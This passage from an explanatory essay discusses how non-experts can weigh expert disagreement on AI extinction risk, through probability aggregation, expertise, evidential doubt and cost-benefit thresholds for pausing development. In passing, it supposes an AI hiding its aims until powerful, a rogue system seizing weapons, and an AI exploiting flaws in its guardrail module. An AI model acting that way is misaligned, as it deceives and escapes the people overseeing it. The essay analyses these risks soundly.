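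The arithmetic mean suits an outsider who thinks that either Ng or Bengio has understood the problem, with a 50% chance of each. The geometric mean is more natural if both numbers are noisy readings of the same quantity and the noise multiplies or divides it. Neither method is right if the experts have separate evidence. If an outsider starts from even odds, three experts with independent reasons for saying 80% should together raise the probability to 98%, because their odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 64 to 1. In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), the combined answer therefore depends on how correlated the experts are, and it is usually close to a simple weighted average when they are well calibrated and highly correlated.

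However, Ng and Bengio estimated different things, and no formula can correct for that. Ng's estimate is for extinction within 100 years, while Bengio's is for a catastrophic outcome with no deadline. A person could in principle accept both numbers by expecting a great many disasters that leave survivors. The 10% and the 0.016% therefore only illustrate the method and don't estimate anything in particular.

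Even if Bengio had answered Ng's question, an outsider would do better to ask how much to trust each number. Even a 1% chance that Ng has badly misjudged the steps could raise his estimate to about one in 10,000. The geometric mean would then rise about thirtyfold, from 0.016% to 0.5%.

### Who is an expert on this question?

Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, and can use them to answer new questions. By that standard it is unclear whether anyone is an expert on human extinction by AI, because nobody has shown that they can answer the main question. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the existing evidence and arguments well but may still draw the wrong conclusion. Many AI safety researchers meet this weaker standard, as do LeCun and Mitchell. A machine learning professor who has never read the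 arguments does not, even if their research is excellent.

The factual question also has several parts, and different people know about each.

| Question | Who is likely to know most | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Will superintelligence come soon? | Machine learning researchers, forecasters and staff at leading AI companies | Limits on money, chips or data; progress outside their own approach |
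| Can people control it? | Alignment and computer security researchers | Faults that appear only in systems stronger than any they have studied |
| Would failure be permanent? | Specialists in disease, war, infrastructure and government | How an opponent more intelligent than people would behave |

On this view Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have the most authority on the first question and some on the second. None of them has special knowledge of how many people would survive an engineered plague. Ng's experience of starting companies might help him judge how quickly businesses will adopt AI, but it is little help in judging whether a rogue system could seize weapons. Superforecasters have proved their skill on a wide range of subjects, though mostly in forecasts that look only a year or two ahead.

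Jack Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes experts who decide autonomously from experts who have different perspectives. The three Turing laureates clearly make up their own minds, but they have much the same perspective on AI. An epidemiologist or a historian of arms races would bring a different one, but might misunderstand the technology. An outsider should therefore ask them about survival or arms races rather than ask for a single probability of doom.

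Machine learning researchers, superforecasters and people who work on existential risk give such different estimates that the choice of which group to trust can decide the answer. An outsider who picks a group because its answer seems sensible is relying on their own opinion and calling it deference to experts. It is safer to choose the group that knows the most about each part of the question, and to notice when that choice changes the answer.

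### Doubt is not an estimate of zero

The worked example put every skeptic in the same category, although Ng thinks the risk is tiny and Mitchell mainly thinks that the case for it lacks evidence. Someone can think the evidence is lacking without thinking the risk is tiny.

Suppose an expert such as Mitchell would call the case unproven half the time, whether or not the risk is substantial. Her opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds. If the example has two concerned experts and only two real skeptics, all independent, the probability rises from 43% to 57%.

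Doubt can still count against the danger if good evidence of it should have appeared by now. Suppose there is a 70% chance that clear evidence would still be missing if the risk were substantial, and a 95% chance if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, which would lower an outsider's probability that the risk is substantial from 50% to 42%. The size of the drop depends on how early warning signs would appear. Concerned experts who expect an AI to hide its aims until it is powerful would put the 70% figure close to 95%. Their view is then harder to refute, but they also can't treat the absence of warning signs as evidence for it.

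Likewise, a concerned expert who says that nobody can rule out extinction hasn't given a reason to think it likely. An outsider should treat this statement and the skeptic's as expressions of uncertainty, and look for what else the two experts know.

### When is a small risk worth acting on?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates disagreement about what to believe from disagreement about what to do. Two people can agree that the chance of extinction is 1% and still disagree about whether to pause AI development, because they expect different results from a pause.

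A simple comparison shows why a low probability may be enough. About 8 billion people are alive. A 1% chance that they all die is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths, while a chance of one in 10 million is equivalent to 800. A precaution that saves lives on average satisfies:

p > C / (r × N)

Here p is the probability of extinction, r is the fraction of that probability the precaution removes, N is the number of people alive, and C is the number of lives lost because of the precaution.

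Suppose a one-year pause removes a twentieth of the risk but delays medical advances that would have saved 600,000 people. The pause is worthwhile if the risk exceeds C / (r × N), which is 600,000 / (0.05 × 8 billion), or 0.15%. Bengio's estimate of 20% and the typical machine learning researcher's 5% are both well above that threshold. Ng's one in 10 million is far below it, and the median skeptic's 0.12% in the 2023 forecasting study is just below it.

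All the inputs except the population are again invented. A pause might not reduce the risk, or might increase it by letting a less careful developer take the lead, in which case no probability of catastrophe would justify pausing. Counting future generations would greatly lower the threshold. But the example shows which disagreements matter for policy. The decision would be the same whether the risk was 5% or 20%, but would change if it was one in 10 million.

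Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can also mislead. Nobody can reliably distinguish a risk of one in 10 million from one in 10 billion, and at that level many imagined disasters would deserve equal attention. So a person who shares Ng's estimate can reasonably refuse to act on it. Concerned experts don't need to rely on such tiny numbers, because they think the risk is far greater. People ordinarily act on larger risks, and few would board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing.

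### Judging the arguments directly

Outsiders don't need to weigh the researchers when they can judge the arguments themselves, and sometimes they can. For example, anyone who knows a little probability can see the weakness in Ng's multiplication, no matter who points it out.

Goldman calls this direct justification, and thinks novices can seldom achieve it. Experts' arguments usually include claims that only another expert can check. An outsider can follow LeCun's plan to put guardrails into the cost module, and Byrnes's objection that an AI would search for plans that the module scores wrongly. But it takes technical knowledge to judge how often that would happen, or whether a better design could prevent it. The outsider also doesn't know which replies are missing from the discussion.

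A novice may still be able to judge the argument indirectly, by watching how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection while the other keeps ignoring the strongest points, the first probably knows more. But Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Written exchanges such as the 2019 one between LeCun and Russell are probably a better guide than the Munk Debate, because readers can check whether someone answered the question and quick speakers have less of an advantage.

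An outsider's own judgment of the arguments is also evidence, but it is usually weak. Suppose you would find the case for danger convincing 60% of the time if it were right and 50% of the time if it were wrong. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which raises the 43% in the worked example to 47%. Someone with a good record of judging technical arguments could move further. Most people have no such record and can't easily tell whether an argument convinced them because it was sound or because it was well written.

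You can also count the same evidence twice when you combine your own judgement with the experts' opinions. If you already accept the argument about subgoals, Hinton's support for it should add weight only for what he knows beyond the argument, such as how well neural networks have learned to reason. The same applies if you accept LeCun's comparison with jetliners and then cite him as an authority for it.

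Finding a mistake in a skeptic's argument also doesn't show that the risk is high. Showing that Ng's calculation fails removes a reason to believe the risk is one in 10 million, but it could still be one in a million, or 10%. Even if Byrnes is right that LeCun's guardrails have an unsolved problem, someone may still solve it.
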